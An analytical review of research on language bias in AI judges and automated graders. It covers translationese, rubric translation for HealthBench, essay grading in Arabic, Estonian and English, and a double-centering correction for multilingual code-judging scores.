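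These results are compatible with the slight lean towards Chinese in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*. The judges in that paper compared identical content and could call a tie, so a language preference would have had little effect on their verdicts. When the content differs and a judge can't tell which answer is correct, it has to choose on some other basis, and it can always fall back on the language of the answers.

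### Whether fluency explains the preference

Other research had found that judges favour text that a language model finds easy to predict. English answers might win simply because models have seen so much English. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with perplexity, which is closely related to the negative log-likelihood that Zhou and colleagues used, but averages over tokens instead of summing them:

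perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | question and earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text was less predictable. Unusual phrasing can raise perplexity even if the content is familiar, so the researchers first collected each judge's own answer to the question. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the two options in the style of that answer, and only the tokens carrying the actual answer counted toward the perplexity.

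The experiment measured a judge's preference as the log-probability of replying "1" minus the log-probability of replying "2". For M-Prometheus, this preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity between the answers, so less predictable answers tended to lose. But the difference in perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

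Two regressions, similar to those of Zhou and colleagues, then tested whether language matters beyond perplexity. In simplified form, they are:

preference = *α*₀ + *α*₁ · (difference in log perplexity)

preference = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · (difference in log perplexity) + *γ*(*ℓ*)

Here *γ*(*ℓ*) is a fixed amount for each pairing of English with language *ℓ*. The second equation predicted preferences better than the first. The improvement was largest for languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

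This is good evidence against perplexity as the only cause, but it probably overstates the role of language. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand, and a noisy measure of fluency makes the effect of language look larger, as the paper acknowledges. A judge that can't understand a Yoruba answer will also tend to reject it when it is correct, and the regression can't distinguish this from bias against Yoruba.

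### Human text against machine translation

Translation can affect a judge's choice even when both answers are in the same language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, asked judges to choose between a human text and a back-translated version, which a machine had translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%, so that judges couldn't simply reward the longer one.

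Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The bias measure is calculated only from pairs where the judge chose the same version both times, and it is the share of those pairs in which the judge chose the machine version. If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs and chooses the machine version in 48 of those 80, its bias is 48/80 = 0.60. The other 20 pairs are excluded because the judge's choice changed with the order.

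Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 30 languages, with 200 pairs in each. It chose the machine version more often in languages with less available text. They interpret this as a growing preference for translationese, but a judge that couldn't tell the versions apart would choose the machine version about half the time. A rise from near zero towards 0.50 may therefore only mean that the judge is losing the ability to recognise the better text. Only a rate above 0.50 would show a preference for the machine version.

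Their detailed results by language come from a variant in which the rejected version also contained a planted mistake. The judge in this table is a Qwen3 model, tested before and after further training. "DIBJudge" is the correction Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Type of text | Text available in the language | Before training | Ordinary training | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions | High | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
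| | Medium | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | Low | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Reading tests | High | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| | Medium | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Low | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Summaries | High | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | Medium | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| | Low | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

For answers to instructions, the untrained judge's score was 0.05 in English, 0.09 in Hindi, 0.34 in Zulu and 0.47 in Yoruba. The score was lower in Nepali (0.11), which is in the group with the least text, than in Vietnamese (0.17), which is in the group with the most, so scarcity of text isn't the only influence. No language exceeded 0.50 in any column, so even in Yoruba the judge chose the human text slightly more often than the flawed one.

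These figures may have little to do with translationese. In one published example, a Chinese answer recommends eating oil in moderation to avoid too much fat. The flawed version is almost identical but recommends moderation to increase fat intake. The published example for summaries inserts false phrases into the human text. Only the reading-test example combines a planted mistake with back-translated wording. If the examples are typical, most of the table shows how often a judge prefers an answer with an obvious error. When judging answers to instructions, it prefers the flawed answer about three times as often in the lowest group as in the highest.

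### Training a judge to ignore traces of translation

Zhang and colleagues looked for features that the winning machine versions shared. Judges chose a machine version more often when the model's internal representation of it (the numbers the model computes from the text) was closer to its representation of English, and when the text was easier to predict from an English translation. Both are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues concede they can't trace the bias to particular training data.

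DIBJudge tries to keep these features away from the judge. During training, one component converts the input into a representation that the judge uses for its verdict. A second component produces a separate representation that should absorb the traces of translation, and the finished judge doesn't use it. Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

*L* = *L*(verdict) + *β* · *L*(compression) + *γ* · *L*(traces) + *λ* · *L*(overlap)

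The verdict term penalises wrong judgments. The compression term limits how much information reaches the judge, so that the judge receives mainly what it needs. The term for traces makes the second representation capture closeness to English and predictability. The overlap term penalises correlations between the two representations. The weights *β*, *γ* and *λ* balance the terms.

To test whether the separation worked, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell human from machine text. It was right 96.1% of the time with the second representation and 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing, with the one the judge uses. With an ordinarily trained judge's representation, it was right 82.4% of the time.

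Zhang and colleagues report that bias was lower than with ordinary training by an average of 80% on reading tests, 56% on answers to instructions and 75% on summaries. They describe the improvement as strongest in languages with little text, but in their table the proportional reduction on reading tests was over 80% for the group of languages with the most text and only 17% for the group with the least.

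The training also raised DIBJudge's accuracy. On the 23 languages of M-RewardBench, it chose the better answer 91.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the same Qwen3 model without the training. Anugraha and colleagues' mR3, which uses the same training data, scored 88.6%. On a benchmark that relies more on native speakers' text, DIBJudge scored 87.5% and mR3 85.3%, so its lead over mR3 isn't limited to translated tests.

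The method requires access to a model's internals, so developers who use GPT or Claude as a judge through an API can't apply it. A judge that can no longer detect traces of translation will grade content more fairly, but it may be worse at grading style, because stilted wording is a legitimate reason for a lower mark.

### Originals compared with translations

Most experiments on language gaps translate English texts, so the versions they compare differ both in language and in whether they are translations. The preference for Chinese in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* could be a preference for GPT-4.1 mini's translations. The high scores that Zhou and colleagues found for Hindi could also be partly due to Google Translate. A uniform bonus for translated text wouldn't explain why Hindi scored higher than Italian, but a bonus that is larger for languages with less text might.

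A general preference for translated text affects some types of judgment more than others. When an evaluator compares two Hindi translations, the preference helps both and mostly cancels out. When it scores a single translation, nothing offsets the preference, and when it compares an English original with a Hindi translation, the preference helps only the Hindi.

Translation can also distort paired choices by making the two answers more alike. If it smooths a clumsy sentence or removes an ambiguity that made one answer worse, judges will look less accurate in Hindi because the choice has become harder. Using professional translators, as *Fairness or Fluency?* did, reduces this risk but can't rule it out. Experimenters could also back-translate the English texts, so that every version has been through translation, or start with some texts written in Hindi and translate them into English.

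### Worse choices alongside higher scores

The judges in these experiments chose less accurately outside English, while Zhou and colleagues' evaluators gave flawed answers higher scores in languages such as Hindi. Both can be true of the same evaluator. Suppose one that overlooks some flaws and some strengths in Hindi gives these average scores out of 5:

| Language | Good answer | Flawed answer | Average | Difference |
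|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Hindi | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The Hindi average is higher, but the two answers are harder to tell apart. If single scores vary around these averages along a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the chance of ranking the pair correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(difference / (*σ*√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With *σ* = 1, the evaluator ranks 92% of English pairs correctly but only 71% of Hindi ones. Zhang and colleagues' results with planted mistakes support the idea that judges miss more flaws in languages with little text. But a general bonus for Hindi combined with noisier judgments would produce the same pattern, and none of the three experiments on paired choices collected the single scores needed to tell these explanations apart.

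Repeating the same request wouldn't reveal inflated scores, because the same inflation would appear in every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this kind of error in essay grading, where each judge scored consistently but erred in its own direction.

A judge can favour English in direct comparisons and still give Hindi higher scores when it rates answers one at a time, because it doesn't necessarily choose by scoring each answer and picking the higher number. In Yagubyan's experiment, judges often picked a clear winner even though their separate scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10. A scholarship committee using the same judge could therefore favour Hindi essays if it scored each essay alone, and English essays if it compared them in pairs.

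## Grading students' work and applying a rubric

Besides ranking students' work, a teacher has to work out what each student got wrong and what to tell them. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury et al., 2025) tested six models on four classroom tasks in English and six other languages. The models were generally less accurate outside English, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the task.

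### Four classroom tasks

In the first task, a model reads a multiple-choice maths question and a student's wrong answer, then picks the misconception behind it from four options. For example, a student who says the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4 has probably confused factors and multiples.

The second task is to choose the right feedback from four comments. One student calculates that a film starting at 8.50pm and lasting 2 hours 52 minutes will end at 11.02pm. The right comment reminds him that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100.

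In the third task, the model tutors a weaker model that plays a student with a wrong solution. The tutor has to lead the student to the right answer without giving it away. Its score combines how often the student gets the right answer with how often the student gets it without being told.

The fourth task is the closest to grading. Gupta and colleagues machine-translated short English sentences and made a worse version of each translation by replacing one word with a random word from another sentence. In one Arabic example, "tomato" became "apple". The model graded both versions from 1 to 5 and passed if it gave the worse one a lower grade. Random grades would pass about 40% of the time, because the two grades would be equal in a fifth of cases and the worse version would get the lower grade in half of the rest.

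The table shows averages over the six models with instructions in English, calculated from the study's results.

| Language | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring | Grading translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 41% | 81% | Not tested |
| Ukrainian | 94% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
| Arabic | 92% | 35% | 75% | 99% |
| Hindi | 92% | 36% | 74% | 83% |
| Persian | 92% | 34% | 69% | 95% |
| Czech | 95% | 37% | 33% | 98% |
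| Telugu | 90% | 31% | 37% | 53% |

The models found misconceptions almost as well in other languages as in English. However, tutoring scores in Czech and Telugu were less than half the English score. Weak Czech can't be the whole reason, since the same models did well on the other Czech tasks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the Czech tutoring conversations kept switching distractingly between levels of formality. The Czech tutoring score also depends on how well the model playing the student handles Czech.

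Feedback scores are low even in English because the models tended to choose the comment written for the correct answer, reasoning that it would give the student the most information. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the intended comment only 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scores therefore partly reflect how the models interpreted the request.

All the non-English material was machine-translated, so Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gaps to the models alone. But they suggest that if at least one model does well in a language, the translation must have been good enough. GPT-4o found 95% of the misconceptions in Telugu, so Command-A's 86% reflects its own weakness.

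The check is less reassuring for grading Telugu translations, where the best model passed 81% of the time with English instructions and Command-A only 25%. A model can score below 40% by often giving both versions of a translation the same grade. It may have missed the wrong word, or it may have rated both versions as bad, since an automatic measure of quality rated the Telugu translations well below those in the other languages. Accuracy is the same whether a model gives both versions a 5 or a 1, so this study can't show whether the models were lenient.

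### Instructions in English or in the student's language

Gupta and colleagues repeated every task, except tutoring, with translated instructions. Average accuracy in languages other than English was 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones, and they recommend keeping instructions in English.

This advice applies least well to grading. On the translation-grading task, four of the six models did better with translated instructions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 52% to 82% in Telugu. The overall average for this task fell slightly only because Claude's average fell from 94% to 66%. Without Claude, the overall average rises from 86% to 90%.

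A few large drops also account for much of the English advantage on the other tasks. With translated instructions, Mistral Large fell from 90% to 36% on misconceptions in Telugu, and Claude fell from 93% to 57% in Ukrainian, while GPT-4o hardly changed in either language. A developer would therefore learn more from testing the model she plans to use than from the average across models.

The choice of instructions also affects the study's headline averages. Over the first three tasks, these are 70.9% for English and 63.1% for Hindi, combining results from English and translated instructions. With only English instructions and equal weight for each task, the gap between the two languages shrinks from 7.8 to 5.4 points.

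### Arabic essays and the 49.49% gain

*How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (Ghazawi and Simpson, 2025) uses real student work, so translation quality was not a problem. The dataset contains 2,046 answers that undergraduates at Umm Al-Qura University wrote to 12 exam questions. Each AI evaluator gave a mark from 0 to 5, which the researchers compared with the course director's mark.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for identical marks and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

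QWK = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got mark *i* from one grader and *j* from the other, *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated, and *N* is the number of possible marks. Because the weight *w* grows with the square of the difference, a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, so the two statistics aren't comparable.

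Ghazawi and Simpson tried different instructions for GPT-4 on three of the questions. The short instructions asked only for a mark from 0 to 5. The detailed ones added the exam question, the rubric and a model answer. A mixed version described the task in English but gave the question, rubric and model answer in Arabic, the language of the essays.

| Instructions | Narrative question | Source-based question | Argumentative question |
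|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Arabic | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Short, English | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Detailed, all English | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Detailed, mixed | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

They report that mixing the languages brought a gain of 49.49%. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the last two rows reproduce the figure exactly:

0.24 / 0.24 − 1 = 0%
0.66 / 0.41 − 1 = 61.0%
0.60 / 0.32 − 1 = 87.5%
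average = 49.49%

The 49% gain is an average relative rise in QWK for one model, GPT-4, on three questions, not a 49% increase in the number of essays it marked correctly. There was no gain on the narrative question. When the instructions also included graded example answers, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 14%.

Ghazawi and Simpson describe the gain as an improvement over instructions written only in Arabic or only in English. But their comparison doesn't include detailed instructions written entirely in Arabic, so it shows an improvement only over the English ones.

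This result is better evidence for keeping the grading material in the student's language than for instructing in English. Both detailed versions described the task in English, but one gave the question, rubric and model answer in English and the other gave them in the language of the essays. Agreement with the human marks was higher in the second version on two questions out of three. We can't tell which of these materials mattered. GPT-4 may simply be better at comparing an Arabic essay with an Arabic model answer.

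Ghazawi and Simpson trained a version of Llama 2 to mark essays. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.51 with mixed-language instructions, 0.46 with English ones and 0.27 with Arabic ones. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, so a model trained on more Arabic might do just as well with everything in Arabic.

The language of the instructions mattered less than having essays to learn from. AraBERT, a much smaller model built for Arabic, reached 0.88 across the whole dataset after training on about 1,400 of the marked essays. GPT-4 reached 0.45 without examples and 0.64 with them. AraBERT takes no instructions, so their language is not a concern, but a university needs many marked essays to train it.

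### Changing only the rubric

A cleaner way to test the effect of the rubric's language is to keep the answer fixed and translate only the rubric. *Judging the Judges* mentions exploratory checks of this kind on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The criteria are all in English. When the user asked in Spanish, English answers often scored higher than Spanish ones, even though a Spanish speaker may not be able to read them. Translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers.

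The effect of translating the rubric is stronger evidence of unequal grading than the English answers' higher scores, because only the criteria changed. The English answers may have contained better advice, since many models know more in English. However, the higher grades under the translated rubric aren't necessarily more accurate. If the translation made a strict criterion vaguer, the Spanish answers would gain without deserving to. The paper gives no figures for either check and no human grades to compare with the AI grades.

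Other judges might also react differently. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the rubric and instructions together, one judge's scores rose and another's fell.

An earlier HealthBench study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese. GPT-4.1 answered in Japanese and then graded the answers against the English criteria. The average score was 0.446, compared with 0.479 for GPT-4.1 in English.

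| What the criteria cover | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 |
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 |

Accuracy held up better than communication and instruction following. To Hisada and colleagues, this suggested that GPT-4.1 kept its medical knowledge in Japanese but phrased its answers in ways that didn't earn credit under the English criteria. (Their text gives a lower Japanese figure for communication quality, 0.586.) GPT-4.1 could also be worse at following instructions in Japanese. The researchers graded each answer only once and took the English scores from the original HealthBench paper, which handled negative scores differently, so the overall gap of 0.033 is a rough estimate. They also didn't try a Japanese rubric, which would have shown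 how much of the gap came from the English one.

### Translating a rubric and adapting it

One of their examples shows why a translated rubric may not be enough. GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese-speaking user with newly diagnosed diabetes to eat lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans). The criterion required advice to eat more protein to feel full, and gave tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt as examples. The grader failed the answer, partly because it didn't mention those foods.

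Translating this criterion into Japanese would leave cottage cheese on the list, while adapting it would replace cottage cheese with foods that people in Japan commonly eat, so the tofu and natto would count. The answer might still fail, however, because the grader also faulted it for not recommending more protein for fullness. That omission has nothing to do with Japanese food, so the example is less clearly a case of cultural mismatch than Hisada and colleagues suggest.

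Another criterion could do harm if used unchanged in Japan. It was written for a user with psoriasis and concerns short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid. The drug is available only by prescription in Japan, so an answer that satisfied the criterion would be bad advice there. Fixing the criterion requires knowledge of Japanese medicine as well as translation skill.

Hisada and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how common such problems are. It classed 82.1% of the conversations as suitable for Japan without changes, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. It classed 57.1% of the criteria as needing adjustment and 3.8% as unusable. No medical expert checked these labels. The criteria counts add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so each label apparently covers all the criteria for one conversation. If so, a single foreign phone number could get a whole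 set labeled as needing adjustment, and the share of individual criteria with a problem would be much lower than 61%.

Adapting a rubric makes scores harder to compare across languages. When the criteria for the Japanese answers differ from those for the English ones, equal scores no longer mean that the answers did equally well on the same test. The International Baccalaureate accepts a similar loss of comparability when it sets separate literature papers in each language. An education ministry could limit this loss by adapting only the criteria that depend on local facts and translating the rest.

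### School-leaving essays in Estonian

The rubric for Estonia's national exams follows the country's own curriculum, so it avoids this problem. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 1,545 essays from 2024 trial exams, about half by ninth-graders and half by twelfth-graders. Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers, so the study is a good test of grading in a smaller language.

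Two examiners had scored each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories, such as argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, for a maximum of 27 points. Each model read every essay nine times, scoring one category each time, so that its score for spelling couldn't affect its score for argumentation. The paper's example prompt is in English, with the essay in Estonian. The table compares the models' totals with the average of the two examiners' totals.

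| School year and model | Average difference from examiners | Average size of error | Totals within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9th, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12th, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1, stricter instructions | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |
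| 12th, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The best models were off by less than 3 points out of 27 on the ninth-grade essays. On the twelfth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 was off by almost 5 points, nearly always in the student's favour, and telling it to be stricter barely helped. Between 36% and 68% of AI scores fall within the human range in Karjus and colleagues' table, although they conclude that the scores always do.

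That range can also be wider than the gap between the two examiners' totals. Its lower end is the sum of the lower human score in each category, and its upper end is the sum of the higher scores. Suppose one examiner gives 2 for vocabulary and 1 for punctuation, and the other gives 1 and 2. Both give a total of 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4, so a model's total of 2 or 4 would fall within it without matching either examiner's total.

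However, the comparison with individual examiners is a little unfair to the models, because only the examiners' marks count towards the average used as the standard. If two examiners give 14 and 18, the average is 16, so each is only 2 points off even though they disagree by 4.

Human grades are also an imperfect standard. In the real twelfth-grade exam of 2024, 8.5% of about 7,700 essays needed a third examiner because the first two disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

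The study covers only Estonian, so it can't measure a gap between languages, but it shows that evaluators' leniency can vary within one language. On the same ninth-grade essays, Gemini 1.5 Pro was too strict and GPT-4.1 too lenient. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too strict with ninth-graders and too lenient with twelfth-graders. A single offset for Estonian, like those Zhou and colleagues calculated for each language, would have made one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's two errors worse.

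For spelling, punctuation and formatting, Karjus and colleagues got better results from statistical models that used Estonian correction tools and learned from the examiners' scores. These models could give fractional scores, which made it easier to come close to an average of two examiners. But the difference in results was large enough that a purpose-built tool still seems the better choice for these categories, and a school system could use a different evaluator for the others.

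### The writer's first language

AI evaluators can also score writers differently depending on their first language, even when every essay is in English. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Gemma 3 trained for essay scoring to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model gave native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scores 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a 5-point scale than native speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

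This could be bias, but the bands are broad enough to hide real differences in quality. The human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium-band essays are probably nearer the top of that band on average. Gayed considers both explanations possible. He rules out an uneven mix of first languages in the training essays as the cause, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written about the same number of those, but the model scored Korean speakers' essays below the average for their band and Spanish speakers' above it.

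Telling a model about the writer can change its feedback. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four older models comment on 600 English essays by eighth-graders, with and without a line saying that the student was officially an English language learner. With that line, the comments on the same essays focused more on spelling, verbs and vocabulary, and used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. The 20 words most typical of this feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. Tan and colleagues picked those words because they were more common in that feedback, so some increase was guaranteed, and the words themselves are more informative than the size of the increase. They suggest that a student whose argument lacks evidence may get comments on her verb tenses instead.

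Neither experiment varies the language of the request or the essay. But if a student writes to a chatbot in Hindi about her English essay, the model might infer, without being told, that English is not her first language.

### The same essay in several languages

The most direct way to test whether students get equal criticism would be to submit one student essay in several languages and compare the written comments. A brief search of research papers found no such experiment. *Claude's values across models and languages* compares the warmth and rigor of feedback, but on different work in each language. Zhou and colleagues used the same answers in every language but compared only scores. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which AI grades largely matched human grades for essays in German, Italian and Czech. Agreement within each language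 doesn't show that one essay would get the same comments in all three.

An AI evaluator's scores don't always match its comments, even within one language, so scores are a poor substitute for comments. *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (2025) found that when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed the correctness of Basque learners' writing, their feedback matched their scores poorly. A smaller model trained on marked Basque essays was more consistent.

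## Scoring software in eight languages

A translated essay or answer may be slightly better or worse than the original. Software largely avoids this problem because a judge model can inspect the same files whatever language its instructions are in. In August 2026, Mahmood and colleagues had six judge models check the same programs with prompts in eight languages. The judge that gave the highest scores in English did not do so in Arabic or Spanish. The researchers proposed a correction that puts the judges in the same order in every language.

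### The programs and the judges

The 55 tasks come from DevAI, a benchmark that Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). Each task is to write a small piece of AI software that meets a list of requirements, and there are 365 requirements across all the tasks. One task is to write a script that hides text in images. The script must follow the instructions in a certain blog post, the images must have 1080p resolution, and some of them must contain the word "FUTURE". Three AI coding systems (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) each wrote a program for every task. The August paper confusingly calls these systems "judge frameworks", although in the studies it builds on they wrote the software and did not judge it.

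For each requirement, the judge looked at the program's files and decided whether the program met it. The program's score was the percentage of requirements met. Six judges, eight languages, 55 tasks and three coding systems made 7,920 runs. The requirements, the judge's instructions and its explanations were in the language being tested, so only the software stayed the same across languages.

Five of the languages come from an earlier study by the same researchers, *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026). Native speakers with graduate-level training reviewed that study's translations. The August paper added Japanese, Spanish and Swahili but doesn't describe a similar review for them. The table shows the earlier study's average scores.

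| Judge | English | Arabic | Turkish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 26.2 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2 | 51.7 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.7 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

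### Generous judges and good judges

Both papers rank the judges by these averages and call the highest-scoring judge the "strongest" or "top-ranked". The August paper also calls a judge's general level of scoring its "skill". But all the judges examined the same programs, so a higher average means only that a judge accepted more requirements, not that it judged them more accurately.

Human verdicts give a rough idea of what the scores should be. Zhuge and colleagues had three experts inspect the original programs and argue until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours of work in total. The experts found that the three coding systems met 22%, 45% and 43% of the requirements, an average of 37%. Neither later paper says whether its judges saw those same programs. If they did, GPT-4o's English average was about 8 points too high and GPT-5.4's about 28 points too low. Gemini's Hindi average was the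 highest, but it would be about 17 points too high, further from the experts' average than GPT-5.4's, which would be about 13 points too low. An average far from 37% means that many verdicts were wrong, though a judge could also average close to 37% while accepting the wrong requirements.

Timeouts may partly explain the lowest scores. The researchers limited each request to 30 seconds, with up to three retries. Qwen took 534 seconds per program, or about 80 seconds per requirement, so many of its requests probably timed out. DeepSeek took about 33 seconds per requirement. If a missing reply counted as a "no", some of the apparent strictness was due to slow replies.

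When a judge works properly, a low score can be a sign of careful review. GPT-4o gave much lower scores in Arabic than in English. Mahmood and colleagues explain that in Arabic it more often rejected placeholder files and unresolved warnings, and that it required a file's contents before accepting a coding system's account of its own work. A careful human reviewer would do the same, although the paper describes Arabic as GPT-4o's weakest setting.

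The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 20 tasks with the requirements in Hindi and the judge's instructions in English. It averaged 23.2, compared with 42.8 when everything was in Hindi. In Arabic, the same change made almost no difference (24.1 and 23.7). The researchers treat the fall in Hindi as a deterioration, but without human verdicts we know only that GPT-4o became stricter. On the full set of tasks, GPT-4o's averages were nearly the same with all-English and all-Hindi prompts, so a tester who compared only those two would have concluded that language hardly affected this judge.

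### Seven pairs of judges change places

Mahmood and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of the six judges. In seven pairs, the judge that gave higher average scores in one language gave lower average scores in another. All seven reversals remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 15 pairs. In the largest, GPT-4o's average score was 35.63 points higher than the average GPT-5.4 gave in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish.

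GPT-4o is in four of the seven pairs, and all four were tested between Spanish and another language. In the five original languages, it always scored above GPT-5.4, Sonnet and DeepSeek, so its reversals with those three judges depend on the added languages. A fault in the Spanish prompts that affected GPT-4o more than the other judges could have contributed to these reversals. Its reversal with Gemini is more secure because it also appears between English and Arabic. GPT-4o was 9.5 points higher in English and Gemini was 25.5 points higher in Arabic, with translations that native speakers had reviewed.

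GPT-4o came first in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini came first in the other five languages. GPT-4o's lead in Turkish was 0.2 points, and its lead in Chinese was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody repeated the runs to see how much the scores vary, but each average covers 165 programs, so random changes in single verdicts should mostly cancel out.

### Double centering

The proposed correction is double centering, a standard operation in the analysis of variance. It splits a judge's average score in a language into how high the judge scores overall, how high all the judges score in that language, and a remainder. The correction removes only the remainder.

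Suppose two judges score the same software in English and Spanish, with these invented results:

| | English | Spanish | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Judge B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Language average | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The overall average is 60. Judge A's scores average 5 points above that, and so do English scores, so we would expect A to give 60 + 5 + 5 = 70 in English. It gave 80, so the correction subtracts 10. In Spanish, we would expect A to give 60 + 5 − 5 = 60. It gave 50, so the correction adds 10. For judge B, the expected scores are 60 − 5 + 5 = 60 in English and 60 − 5 − 5 = 50 in Spanish, so the correction adds 10 to its English score and subtracts 10 from its Spanish score.

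| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, corrected | 70 | 60 |
| Judge B, corrected | 60 | 50 |

In general, the amount to subtract for judge *b* in language *ℓ* is

*β̂*(*ℓ*, *b*) = *S̄*(*ℓ*, *b*) − *S̄*(*b*) − *S̄*(*ℓ*) + *S̄*

where *S̄*(*ℓ*, *b*) is the judge's average in that language, *S̄*(*b*) is its average over all languages, *S̄*(*ℓ*) is the average of all judges in that language, and *S̄* is the overall average. With 55 tasks, the researchers calculate this amount once for each judge and language and subtract it from the score for every task. The calculation needs no human grades.

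Judge A now scores ten points above judge B in both languages, but both judges still score the same software ten points higher in English than in Spanish. Double centering can't remove an advantage that all the judges give to a language, because that advantage is part of the expected score. A separate offset for each judge in each language, like those Zhou and colleagues calculated, would remove the English advantage. Judge A's score would be 65 in both languages and judge B's would be 55, but the offsets wouldn't show whether those scores are right.

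The real scores contain such a difference. Across the six judges, the same programs averaged 26.0 in Hindi and 20.4 in English, and double centering on those five languages would not change that gap. Hindi also scored highest in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with identical answers. Here, though, Sonnet gave lower scores in Hindi than in English.

### A more consistent order

Mahmood and colleagues measured how similar the judges' order was from one language to another using Kendall's *τ*:

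*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

*τ* is 1 if two languages put all the judges in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. To test the correction on new tasks, the researchers drew 55 tasks at random, allowing repeats, which left out about 20 each time. They calculated the corrections from the drawn tasks and applied them to the others. Over 1,000 repetitions, the correction raised the average *τ* from 0.650 to 0.902, which means about 14 of the 15 pairs of judges were in the same order in two languages, up from about 12.

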